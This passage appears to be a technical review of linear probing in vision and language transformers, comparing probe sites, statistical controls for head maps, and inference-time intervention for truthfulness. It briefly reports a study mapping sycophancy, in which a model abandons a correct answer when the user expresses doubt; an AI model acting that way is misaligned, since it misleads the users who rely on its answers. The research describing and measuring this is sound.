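The MLP activation performed best on seven datasets, all of them corrupted images or drawings. Odonnat and colleagues call it the best site overall because of this win rate. However, its average accuracy is the same as the residual stream's, because it was five to seven points less accurate on Cifar10, Flowers102 and Pets, which offset its smaller but more frequent gains elsewhere. Someone who doesn't know in advance how unusual the images will be would therefore gain no accuracy on average by switching to it from the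 stream.

They suggest that the wider space inside the MLP separates features, and that projecting back to the stream's width makes the classes harder to separate. Linear algebra supports the second part, since the activation in this model is four times as wide as the stream and the projection must therefore erase at least three quarters of its dimensions. The MLP output is also only one layer's contribution, so it lacks what earlier layers wrote except where the MLP has passed it on.

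On the noisy images, the MLP activation was the best site to probe in intermediate layers, but probing accuracy there fell sharply near the end of the network. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on a dataset before probing it, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. They conclude that the final layers lose their advantage because the images differ from the pretraining data.

### More than 144,000 probes on 24 models

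In November, the same group expanded the comparison in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), training more than 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and 9 language models. The vision models have between 22 million and 7 billion parameters and come from four families: ViT, trained on labelled images; DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on unlabelled images; and AIMv2, trained to generate image patches and text. The group tested each vision model on 18 image datasets, giving 270 model-dataset pairs. The language models are Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, tested on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages.

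In every run, the probe read the average of a site's vectors over all the patches or text tokens, leaving out special tokens such as CLS and the start-of-text marker. The baseline was the usual choice in practice, the residual stream at the end of the last layer. For layer ℓ and site *m*, the gain is the difference in test accuracy:

$$g(\ell, m) = \text{acc}(\ell, m) - \text{acc}(\text{last layer}, \text{stream})$$

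From this, the researchers calculated three maximum gains. One searches over layers but always reads the stream, one searches over sites but stays in the last layer, and one searches over both:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{\ell}\, g(\ell, \text{stream}), \qquad G_{\text{site}} = \max_{m}\, g(\text{last}, m), \qquad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell,\, m}\, g(\ell, m)$$

The gain from choosing layer and site jointly is always at least as large as the gain from choosing either alone, because the joint search includes all the options in the other two searches, so the informative comparison is between layer and site. In vision models, choosing the site within the last layer generally helped more than choosing the layer. In all but one of the language models, choosing the layer helped at least as much as choosing the site.

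The next table shows how often each site was best. In gated MLPs such as Llama's, the "first linear layer" is the branch that goes into the nonlinear function.

| Site | Best site for vision (% of 270 pairs) | Best site for language (of 9 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised stream before attention | 6.3 | 0 |
| Attention output | 7.4 | 0 |
| Stream between attention and MLP | 3.7 | 0 |
| Normalised stream before the MLP | 9.3 | 8 |
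| First linear layer of the MLP | 0.4 | 1 |
| MLP activation | 64.8 | 0 |
| MLP output | 2.2 | 0 |
| Stream after the MLP | 5.9 | 0 |

The whole attention output and the whole MLP output together were best in fewer than 10% of the vision pairs and in none of the language models. The plain residual stream also did badly by this measure, so ranking the stream against sublayer outputs would miss most of what the study found.

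### The best language site is a reading of the stream

For language, Odonnat and colleagues recommend probing the normalised stream before the MLP at 60% of the model's depth. The table compares it with the plain stream at the last layer, the plain stream at 60% depth, and the best of all the sites. Each figure is accuracy averaged over the 24 tasks.

| Model | Stream, last layer | Stream, 60% depth | Normalised stream, 60% depth | Best site |
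|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

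The recommended site scored 2.44 points higher on average than the last-layer residual stream, which is 86% of the gain from the best site. The residual stream at its best layer achieved only 39% of the best site's gain. Using the recommended site brought Gemma 3 12B, without further training, within 0.2 points of EmbeddingGemma, a model Google built from Gemma 3 to produce text embeddings.

These results don't favour sublayer outputs, because the normalised stream before the MLP is the residual stream after rescaling. For Gemma 3 4B, the exception in the table of winners, the best site was the first linear layer of the MLP, which multiplies that same normalised stream by a fixed matrix. A linear probe there can read only what a linear probe on the normalised stream could read. So in all nine models, the best site was either the MLP's normalised input or a linear transformation of it.

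The 2.44-point gain also combines two changes. Moving the probe from the last layer to 60% depth, while still reading the plain stream, added about 0.5 points on average. Switching from the plain stream to the normalised one at that depth added the other 1.9. The effect of each change varied a lot between tasks. On a Polish sentiment task, the change of depth raised accuracy averaged over the models from 44.3% to 53.2%, and the normalised stream raised it only to 55.2%. On an Italian legal task, the change of depth lowered the score by 5.4 points and the normalised stream raised it by 6.6.

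### Scale and pooling in the language runs

The size of this benefit from normalisation is surprising, because Vigneaux and colleagues found almost no difference between the raw and normalised streams when they probed GPT-2 word by word. The November study might differ for at least two reasons, neither of which has much to do with which information the site contains.

Pooling is one case where vector length matters. Suppose a text has ten tokens, nine with stream vectors of length 10 and one with a vector of length 1,000. If the probe reads the plain average, the large vector accounts for 92% of the summed vector lengths. After normalisation, each token contributes about a tenth. If the large vector were the same in every text, the probe's constant term could partly cancel it, but the vector's share of the average would still change with the number of tokens.

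Such vectors are a realistic concern. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a predecessor of the Qwen3 models, compared with maximum values of 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. Odonnat and colleagues excluded the start-of-text marker, where these outliers are common, but others may remain.

The other reason is scale. For the vision runs, the researchers standardised every feature to zero mean and unit variance before fitting the probe. They describe no such step for the language runs, which followed the protocol of the public benchmark MMTEB. That protocol fits a logistic regression to the pooled activations, with at most 100 optimisation steps and a fixed penalty. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations, and an optimiser can also converge slowly when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest.

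The small training sets make both problems worse. MMTEB trains each probe on only 8 to 16 examples per label and repeats this ten times. For a task with two labels, each probe sees at most 32 examples, each a vector of several thousand numbers. Many different linear probes can fit so few training labels, and the penalty, the scale and the stopping point determine which one training produces.

One result in the detailed tables looks very much like a measurement effect. On a news task in Siswati, a language of southern Africa, Llama 3 1B scored 70.8% with the last-layer stream and 51.6% with the plain stream at 60% depth. The normalised stream in the same block scored 74.4%. Apart from normalisation, those two sites differ only in that the plain stream includes the block's MLP output. Adding that output is unlikely to have removed enough information about a story's topic to lower the score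 by 23 points, particularly as the score was high again at the last layer. The task has only 80 documents, so some of the gap could be chance.

A direct test would compare each block's output with the normalised copy that the next block's attention takes as input. The underlying vector is the same, so any difference would come from normalisation alone. The normalised stream before attention was never the best site, which suggests that normalisation isn't the whole explanation and that the attention output added in between, or the different learned constants, also contributed. The count of winners doesn't measure the size of that contribution.

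The reason the site gives better accuracy may not matter to someone who wants a text classifier and will use the benchmark's recipe, but it matters a good deal for a claim about where the model represents something. Standardising the plain residual stream, or normalising each token before averaging, might recover most of the advantage without changing the site.

### Why MLP activations do well on images

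In the vision models, the MLP activation was the best site in 64.8% of pairs. Chance would give about 12.5%, because each type of site supplies one eighth of the candidates. The gains were small where the baseline was already good. On Cifar10, for example, the 307-million-parameter DINOv3 model improved from 98.8% to 98.9%.

Odonnat and colleagues recommend the MLP activation in the last layer as a fixed choice for vision. It beat the baseline in 63.7% of pairs, and they calculate that it recovered 41.9% of the best possible gain, averaged over pairs. The recommendation looks weaker when measured by accuracy. In their full results, the average gain over all 15 models is about 0.3 points out of a possible 2.2, or roughly an eighth.

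Most of the shortfall comes from the 86-million-parameter ViT, which is the same size as the one in the March study and lost 6.6 points on average with the recommended site. Its MLP activations were often better than the baseline in intermediate layers but much worse in the last layer, as in March. Three of the four DINOv3 models also lost a little on average. The other 11 models gained between about 0.4 and 3 points. Searching for the best layer of MLP activations recovered 78.1% of the possible gain, so the recommendation's weakness is its fixed depth.

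Width could also explain the result, since the activation is usually much wider than the residual stream and so gives the probe more weights. The researchers tested this by probing the first linear layer of the MLP, which is exactly as wide as the activation. The table shows average accuracies over the 18 datasets for the 307-million-parameter version of each model family.

| Family | Stream, last layer | First linear layer of the MLP | MLP activation |
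|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

The first linear layer did worse than the stream in all four families, and they conclude that width alone can't explain the gains. That is true of width in the sense of counting coordinates. But the first linear layer is a poor control for the extra capacity that width can give a probe. If $W_1$ is its matrix and $\tilde{x}$ the normalised stream, then for any probe weights *w*

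$$w \cdot (W_1 \tilde{x}) = (W_1^{\top} w) \cdot \tilde{x}$$

Before the nonlinearity, the MLP's hidden layer may have four times as many values as the residual stream, but they span no more dimensions than the stream does, so a linear probe gains no new rules from them. The nonlinearity can spread the activations over many more dimensions, which lets a linear probe draw boundaries that weren't available before. Even an MLP with random weights would provide some of this benefit, so a stronger control would be a random nonlinear layer of the same width. If a probe still did better on the trained activations, the advantage would come from what the MLP has learned.

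By the same equation, a linear probe on the first linear layer and one on the normalised stream before it should reach the same accuracy, given unlimited data, no regularisation penalty and a weight matrix that loses no information. In the March study, the best accuracies at these two sites differed by as much as 2.6 points (48.37% against 45.74% on the clip-art dataset). The fitting procedure alone can produce a gap of that size, and many of the reported differences between sites are smaller.

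The MLP activation can still be a good site to read. The MLP can make combinations of features linearly readable, which is presumably why it helps on unusual images. The amount of training data probably matters too. The vision probes had between 1,020 and 138,000 training images, enough in most cases to make use of a wide vector, while the language probes had 8 to 16 examples per label. That may be one reason MLP activations won so often for images and never for text. On the texture dataset DTD, with only 1,880 training images for 47 classes, the recommended activation site did worse than the stream in three of the four 307-million-parameter models. On the infographic dataset, with 42,560 training images, it did better than the stream in all four.

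Gains were larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between a dataset's average error rate and its best possible gain. Part of this is arithmetic, since a probe that is already right 99.7% of the time can gain at most 0.3 points. In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained probes on clean Cifar10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best possible gain grew and the best site moved to earlier layers.

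### Picking the best site on the test data

The figures for the "best site" are biased upward because the researchers chose it using the same test results they report. They acknowledge this and call the gains "oracle gains" for that reason. A 24-layer model has 192 candidate sites. On a test set of 2,000 images with altered contrast, a probe on the last-layer residual stream of the 307-million-parameter ViT classified 90.2% correctly, with a sampling error of about 0.67 points. If all 192 sites were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would still beat the baseline by about 1.8 points on average.

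The best reported gain on this test set was 1.4 points. Errors at different sites are far from independent, because all sites are tested on the same images and an image that is difficult at one site is often difficult at the others. The actual bias is therefore smaller than 1.8 points, though it could still be a substantial part of the gain. The bias grows with the number of candidates, so it inflates the gain from the joint search over layers and sites more than the gain from the search over layers alone.

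This problem affects the fixed recommendations less. The researchers chose them after seeing the results, but they chose one site for all models of each kind. The recommended language site beat the baseline in 77.8% of 216 model-task combinations and on 21 of the 24 tasks, which is hard to attribute to a lucky choice. The next step would be to test a site chosen in advance on new models and tasks.

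*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* compared four sites in a language model for information about pain and pleasure, but it scored the probes on the same data used to fit them. A probe with thousands of weights can often fit its training labels at any site, so even perfect scores at all four would be little evidence of which one holds the information.

### Why the results differ

The gap between attention outputs and the residual stream is largest for word identity, which is already present at the right position before the first layer. Accuracy from attention outputs was often less than half the stream's on this property. In the March study, however, the attention output came within 0.1 points of the stream on Cifar10. That study probed the CLS token, which starts out identical for every image, so any information it carries about the image must have arrived through attention at some layer.

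Most properties that people want to probe in language models, such as whether a statement is true, lie between these cases. The model has to gather evidence from several positions, but once an earlier layer has done this, the result stays in the residual stream, while later attention outputs may contain none of it. A probe on a single layer's attention output should therefore do well in the layers that gather the evidence and poorly elsewhere, a difference that averaging over layers would hide.

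Pooling also affects the comparison, because a probe that reads the average over all tokens already combines information from the whole text, which is a crude version of what attention does. This removes much of the advantage of attention outputs, since a property spread over many tokens no longer has to reach one position before the probe can read it. The poor results for attention outputs in the November study are therefore weak evidence about probes that read only the last token of a prompt, as many probes on language models do.

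The choice of baseline affects the size of the gains more than their direction. *Model Internal Sleuthing* compared attention and the stream at the same layer, while the November study measured all gains relative to the last layer, which in a language model is a weak baseline for classifying texts. Compared with the plain stream at its best layer, the recommended language site would have gained roughly 1.3 points instead of 2.4, before any correction for scaling.

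## Probing heads one at a time

A probe on a layer's whole attention output can detect a property without identifying which heads supplied it. To find those heads, researchers train a separate probe on each head's output and compare the results.

### Mapping accuracy by layer and head

Researchers first run the model on labelled examples and store every head's output at one token position, usually the last. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers for each example. They then train one probe per head on some of the examples, measure its accuracy on the others, and draw the accuracies as a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head.

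Most code takes each head's vector just before the output projection. For a single head, a linear probe on this vector normally has an exact counterpart on what the head writes to the residual stream, so the choice between them matters little.

The order of the columns is arbitrary, because head 5 in one layer has no special relation to head 5 in the next. Some researchers therefore sort each row by accuracy. This makes the map easier to read, but a sorted row goes smoothly from high to low accuracy even when the differences between heads are pure noise.

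The procedure is best known from inference-time intervention, a steering method that began with a map of truthfulness in LLaMA-7B. Others have since used the procedure for very different properties, such as vulnerabilities in code. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) maps a kind of sycophancy in which a model gives a correct answer and drops it when the user expresses doubt. In Gemma-3-4B, only a small subset of heads, mostly in the middle layers, predicted this behavior well.

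Genadi and colleagues conclude that the signal is most linearly separable in the heads. But their probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% at layer 15, so no head could have beaten it by more than 0.4 points, and a probe on MLP activations reached 97.3%. Probing each head is useful for finding heads that carry the signal, but that doesn't make them a better place to detect it. The residual stream probes were also accurate from the early layers on, which suggests that wording helped the probes. In the paper's example pair of dialogues, only the sycophantic reply opens with an apology. A probe on a head that merely attends to apologies would score well at any later position.

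The number of heads that carry a signal also depends on the property being probed. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) trained a probe on each head of multimodal models, which process video as well as text. Probes on heads in many layers could detect visual noise, but the heads whose probes did well on theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) were concentrated in the middle layers.

### Classifying relations from head writes

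Popovič and Färber studied which activations best identify the relation between two entities, such as "mother" or "crosses" (for a bridge and a river). They gave the model a text with the two names removed, asked it to fill in the blanks, and read the activations just before it produced the second name. By then the context contained the whole text except that name.

The main test used five relations at a time, with five training examples of each. In Llama-3.1-8B, separate head writes reached 91.1%, against 86.8% for the undivided attention state. The gap was much larger in Qwen3-4B, at 89.7% against 75.1%.

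They trained one probe on features from many heads instead of one probe per head. A feature here is one of the 4,096 numbers in the vector a head writes to the residual stream, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 4.2 million of them. For each relation, they ranked the 25 training examples by the feature's value and calculated the ranking's average precision, which is 1 if the five examples of that relation all come first. They kept the 3,000 features with the highest average precision for each relation and trained a linear probe on those.

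Most of the useful information came from outside the first entity. Keeping only the part of each write that came from that entity's last token lowered accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B from 91.1% to 64.6%.

### Whether the site or the selection explains the gain

Separate writes might do better because they contain more information or because they give the selection step more features to choose from. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first explanation is unlikely if the undivided state is the attention output, because that output already determines all 32 writes in its layer. Splitting it adds no information but gives the selection step 32 times as many candidates.

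In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the output matrix maps 4,096 numbers to only 2,560, so the sum loses some of what the heads computed. The separate writes keep that information, which may partly explain the gap of nearly 15 points. This is a guess, since the comparison includes only one such model. This kind of loss can't explain why Qwen3-4B's undivided MLP activations also did worse than those of the Llama models.

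The results with fewer training examples are more informative. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Relations | Training examples of each | Undivided attention state | Separate head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 86.8% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 73.0% | 84.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 58.9% | 42.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 58.8% | 30.8% |

With one example of each relation, the undivided state gives much better results. The activations contain the same information as before, so the reversal must come from the selection and fitting.

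The way average precision is calculated explains much of it. With five relations and one example of each, every feature has its highest value on one of the five examples, so it gets a perfect score for that relation. On average, about 840,000 features tie for first place for each relation, and the choice of 3,000 among them is arbitrary. An arbitrary entry of the undivided state at least combines all 32 heads in a layer, whereas an arbitrary entry of a head write comes from one head, which may contain no information about the relation.

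With five examples of each relation, a feature of pure noise has a 1 in 53,130 chance of ranking a given relation's five examples above the other 20. About 79 of the 4.2 million features would do so by luck, so a list of 3,000 can consist mostly of informative ones. The larger pool is then an advantage, because the selection can pick entries from informative heads and leave out the rest. In the undivided state, those entries are already mixed with the other heads' contributions, and 25 examples are far too few for a probe to learn to subtract them.

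The result also depends on the number of features. With 200 features per relation instead of 3,000, separate writes reached 84.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, less than the undivided state reached with 3,000.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) shows why it is risky to judge features by final accuracy alone. The paper tested different combinations of classifiers and feature rankings. In some cases, a linear classifier using a random ranking, or even one ordered from worst to best, was more accurate than a Gaussian classifier using its own ranking from best to worst. Accuracy depends on both the ranking and the classifier, so a good classifier can be accurate even with a bad ranking.

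A better control for the relation probes would add random combinations of the undivided state's entries to its pool of candidate features until it matched the size of the heads' pool, then run the same selection. If accuracy rose to 91%, the number of candidates would explain the gain. If it stayed near 87%, the division into heads would itself matter, presumably because a head's write is a cleaner feature than a random mixture. Without such a test, the result supports using heads' separate writes as features for small training sets, but it is weak evidence that heads contain anything their sum lacks.

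### Dividing a probe's decision among heads and tokens

An advantage of separate writes is that they make a linear probe's decision easy to take apart. The probe's score for each relation is a sum of features times weights. Popovič and Färber take the weights for the predicted relation and subtract an average of the weights for the other relations, in which the closest competitors count most. If $\Delta W_m$ is the resulting weight on feature $x_m$, then a head's share of the decision is

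$$\text{HeadScore}_h = \sum_{m \in h} \Delta W_m\, x_m$$

where the sum runs over the features from that head. A head's write is itself a weighted sum of value vectors from earlier tokens, so each feature splits exactly into one part per token, $x_m = \sum_j x_{m,j}$. Replacing $x_m$ with $x_{m,j}$ and adding over heads gives a TokenScore for token *j*.

Suppose one head contributes 2.5 towards the relation "crosses" and another contributes −0.5, for a total of 2.0. The first head's 2.5 might consist of 1.8 from the word "crosses" in the text, 0.6 from "river" and 0.1 from everything else. In a sentence about a bridge, the researchers found high scores on "crosses", but also on "Bridge", a word that often appears with the relation but doesn't state it.

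They checked how often such cues misled the probe by comparing TokenScores with how typical each word was of the predicted relation in the training examples. The two were only weakly related (rank correlations of about 0.1), and 5% to 8% of errors fitted the pattern of a probe misled by typical words. However, nearly half of the positive score fell on words typical of the predicted relation, so vocabulary still contributed.

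As Popovič and Färber point out, these scores describe the probe's decision, not the model's computation. They also depend on each feature's zero point. If a feature equals 3 for every input and its weight is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to its head's score each time, even though it can't help distinguish relations. Subtracting each feature's mean first would remove this effect. The token scores can also mislead, because the value vector at "river" may already contain information that earlier layers brought there from other words.

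Concentration can also be measured from HeadScores, as the smallest number of heads that account for 95% of the total absolute score. In a harder test with all 16 relations, the probe was more precise on relations whose score came from fewer heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score in that test, which combines precision and recall, was 99.2% for "constellation" and 39.8% for "part of". But the easy relations also tended to have fewer possible answers (88 constellations, against more than 570,000 objects for "part of") and more similar wording, so it's hard to say whether concentration itself helps.

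### A weak signal in 960 heads

In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) found almost the opposite of a sparse map. They wanted to predict the error in a model's confidence in a multiple-choice option. If the model gives an option probability *p*, the target is 1 − *p* when the option is correct and −*p* when it is incorrect.

DeepSeek-7B-Chat has 30 layers of 32 heads. Each of the 960 heads had its own probe, a small nonlinear network trained on the head's output at the last token of each option. All the options for a question were kept in the same data split. The average R² was 0.022 and the highest was 0.085, so no head explained more than 8.5% of the variance in the target. The 48 heads with the highest R² accounted for 15.8% of the summed R² of all heads, and it took the top 526 to reach 80%.

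Miao and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread diffusely across the attention heads. Their results do show that no small group of heads holds most of it. If every head held an equal share, any 48 heads would hold 5% of the total and it would take 768 to reach 80%. The real distribution is uneven by comparison, but not sharply so.

The low R² values are weak evidence about heads, because the stream did no better in a similar test. Miao and colleagues reduced each layer's stream to its 100 directions of greatest variance and trained linear probes on those. In the later layers, R² was about 0.06 to 0.07, slightly below the best single head. The comparison is rough because the stream results are averages over groups of five layers using linear probes, while the head result is the best of 960 using a nonlinear probe. R² was still rising at 100 directions, so the full stream probably contains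 more information.

The target is hard to predict by design, because it subtracts the model's own confidence and leaves only the error. The full method trains a nonlinear probe on all 4,096 numbers of one layer's residual stream and adds the probe's predictions to the probabilities of the options. This raised DeepSeek-7B-Chat's accuracy from 55.7% to 73.1% on the reading test RACE, and from 50.8% to 54.0% on a subset of the general-knowledge test MMLU, so the stream clearly contains a useful signal. A single probe on all the head outputs in a layer could combine weak signals as the stream probe does, but that comparison is missing.

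### Different measures of concentration

The 526 heads account for 80% of the sum of 960 separate scores. This doesn't mean that a probe needs 526 heads to get 80% of the available accuracy. With an average R² of 0.022, the scores add up to about 21. If the heads were statistically independent, their R² values could add up to at most 1, so the heads must be highly redundant.

Suppose 100 heads carry identical copies of a signal, each with an R² of 0.08. By the summed measure, the signal is as spread out as possible, since it takes 80 heads to reach 80% of the total. Yet a probe on any one head does as well as a probe on all 100. If ten heads instead carry independent parts of the target, each with an R² of 0.08, a probe needs all ten to reach an R² of 0.8.

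The number of heads a combined classifier needs is therefore a separate measure. In *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose the 20 best heads of a vision-language model and classified each new example by a vote among them. Twenty heads gave nearly all the accuracy the method could reach. They were also more accurate than features from two selected layers, with 80.8% versus 79.0% on detecting hallucinations and 86.7% versus 81.8% on satellite images. Although 20 heads make a compact classifier, hundreds of others may carry the same information.

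*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) trains one classifier on the writes of all heads together to recognise which cognitive function a reasoning step uses, and then calculates an importance score for each head. A head's score depends on which other heads the classifier can use. If two heads carry the same signal, the classifier may divide the weight between them or rely on one, so one or both can look less important than they would in separate probes.

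Heads overlap in practice. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reconstructs half of the heads' keys and values from those of at most five other heads, using linear maps. These linear predictions are a better guide to redundancy than the angles between heads' outputs, which *HydraHead* (2026) uses as evidence that heads aren't redundant copies. It found that most layers of Qwen3-1.7B contained at least one pair of heads whose outputs were nearly at right angles. But if one head's output is always a rotated copy of another's, the two can be at right angles and still carry the same information.

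### The best of 1,024 uninformative heads

Suppose that none of the 1,024 heads in a model carries any information about a label, and that a researcher tests each probe on the same 200 balanced validation examples. Each probe is right half the time on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

On average, the highest of 1,024 independent normal values lies about 3.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best head scores about 61%. The top 48 heads average about 57% and would look like a sparse set of specialised heads on a map.

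The number of validation examples matters more than the number of heads. The next table also gives the best of 32 probes, the number trained if each layer's residual stream gets one probe.

| Validation examples | Best of 32 useless probes | Best of 1,024 useless probes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 55% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 52% |

With 200 examples, the best head would beat the best layer by about four percentage points even if no head or layer contained any information about the label. Overlap between heads reduces this effect only slowly. If 1,024 heads behaved like 100 independent ones, the best head would still score about 59% by chance.

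Two studies that measured selection bias found little of it. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), choosing the number of dimensions inside the training data instead of fixing it in advance changed the AUROC of correctness probes by only 0.005 in Qwen2-7B and 0.026 in GPT-2-Large, where the fixed choice scored lower. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on separate data and found that accuracy differed by 0.001 to 0.019. Both studies chose among a dozen or so options with a real signal present, so their results are weak evidence that the bias is also small when picking the best of a thousand heads.

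Scoring heads on the examples that define the probe is worse. Mitra and colleagues average each head's outputs over about 20 examples per class, then count how many of those same examples are closer to their own class's average. Each example pulls that average towards itself, which inflates the count. With two classes and pure noise, about 96% of the examples would be closer to their own class's average in 128 independent dimensions, and about 69% in 10. The ranking can therefore favour heads whose activations spread over many dimensions, whether or not they encode the label. The final accuracies are measured on new examples, so they avoid this problem, but leaving each example out of its own average would make the choice of heads fairer.

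### Fresh data, shuffled labels and repeated splits

The simplest remedy is to choose the heads on one set of examples and report their accuracy on another. In the example above, the best head's accuracy would fall from 61% to about 50% on fresh data. When there are too few examples for a separate test set, nested cross-validation can be used instead, with the whole head selection repeated within each training portion. All versions of the same question should stay on the same side of every split.

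Another way to avoid the problem is to choose heads by a criterion other than probe accuracy. *RECAP* (2026) picked the ten heads that contributed most when a vision-language model's attention returned to the image, before training probes to predict whether the next 20 tokens would be correct. Probes on these heads reached an AUROC of at least 0.66 in every model tested, compared with at most 0.55 for probes on ten random heads.

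Shuffled labels show how well the procedure scores when there is nothing to find. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples of 8,192 numbers each, so it shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and reran everything, including the choice of penalty. For a map of heads, each shuffle should also repeat the choice of the best head. If $T$ is the best head's accuracy on the real labels and $T_b$ is the best head's accuracy in shuffle *b*, possibly a different head each time, then

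$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where *B* is the number of shuffles. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the general form of this test. Testing each head separately and then correcting for 1,024 tests would take more than 20,000 shuffles to reach the usual 5% level, because *p* can't be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1). Comparing best with best needs only 19, though more shuffles give a steadier answer.

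A probe can pass this test even if the model's training did not contribute to the probe's success. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained sentiment probes on BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. A network with random weights still passes on information about which words are in the text, and those words reveal a lot about sentiment. The same control would be useful for head maps, since a random head also mixes information from the words it attends to.

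A third check is to draw the map on two separate halves of the data and compare the top heads. Two random lists of 48 heads out of 1,024 share about two on average, so an overlap of 30 would be strong evidence that the ranking reflects more than chance. A small overlap may mean that the signal is absent, or that it is about equally strong in many heads. If 300 heads were equally good, two lists of 48 would share only about eight, even though every head on both lists carried the signal. This check can't detect a shortcut, because heads that respond to an apology would rank at the top in both halves.

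## Inference-time intervention: using probes to choose which heads to steer

Probe accuracy can also be used to choose which heads to steer. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that most later work on steering heads follows. They wanted to make LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, more truthful. They trained a probe on every head, selected the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted the outputs of those heads while the model wrote its answer.

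### From probe accuracies to a shift

The labelled data came from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions. Li and colleagues paired each question with its reference answers, some true and some false, which gave 5,918 pairs. They ran the model on every pair and used four fifths of the pairs to train a probe on each of the 1,024 heads' activations at the last token. They then measured each probe's accuracy on the remaining pairs and kept the *K* heads with the most accurate probes.

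Each selected head needs a direction and a scale. The direction θ is the mean-difference direction, from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones, rescaled to length 1. The scale σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. At every token the model generates, the method adds a multiple of σθ to the head's output, so the attention output becomes

$$a_i' = \sum_{h=1}^{32} W_O^h \left( z_i^h + \alpha\, \sigma^h \theta^h \right)$$

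Here $z_i^h$ is the output of head *h* at position *i*, $W_O^h$ is that head's output matrix, and α is the steering strength, which is the same for all heads. For heads outside the top *K*, the added term is zero. The method uses the probes to choose the heads and takes the directions from the class averages, so the probes' weights don't appear in the formula.

Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15, which is a very large shift. Suppose the two classes are equally common and normally distributed along θ, and θ separates them with 83% accuracy, about as well as the best probe did. The class averages then lie about 1.4σ apart, so a shift of 15σ is nearly 11 times the distance from the average false answer to the average true one. The multiple is larger in heads that separate the classes less well. The model presumably keeps working because the method shifts fewer than 5% of its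 heads.

### Results on TruthfulQA

The best single head classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly, and a probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%. Luck can't explain the best head's score, since the best of 1,024 useless heads would reach only about 55% on that many balanced pairs. The choice of which heads make the top 48 is less certain. Near an accuracy of 75%, the sampling error is about 1.3 points, which means many heads just above and below the cut-off may be equally accurate.

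Inference-time intervention raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Requiring answers to be informative matters because a model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. With the same amount of labelled data, about 300 pairs, the method did better than fine-tuning LLaMA-7B but worse than putting examples in the prompt.

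A fine-tuned GPT-3 labeled the answers as true or false. In an online discussion of *Inference-Time Intervention*, one reader who looked through the answers guessed that 10–20% of these labels were wrong. The same reader thought much of the gain came from style, because the steered model sounded more careful and hesitant. Such answers score well on TruthfulQA, so the result doesn't establish that the 48 directions represent truth.

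Another weakness is that answers to the same question can appear in both the training and validation sets, because Li and colleagues split the question-answer pairs at random instead of splitting by question. Each question has about seven pairs. For a question with seven, the chance that a validation pair has no other answer to the same question in the training set is 0.2⁶, or less than 1 in 10,000. The question alone can't reveal the label, since it has both true and false answers, but true answers often paraphrase one another. Training on "the seeds pass through your body" therefore gives a probe some help in classifying "you digest the seeds". Each head's probe has only 128 weights and can't memorise hundreds of questions, so the overlap probably inflates the 83.3% accuracy only a little. It could still favour heads that encode an answer's topic over heads that encode whether the answer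 is true.

This problem largely does not affect the steering results. For those, the researchers split the questions themselves in half, using one half to choose heads and directions and the other to test the steered model.

### One constant vector per layer

The shift in each head doesn't depend on the token or the prompt. Li and colleagues point out that one can therefore move it out of the sum:

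$$a_i' = a_i + b, \qquad b = \alpha \sum_{h \in S} \sigma^h\, W_O^h \theta^h$$

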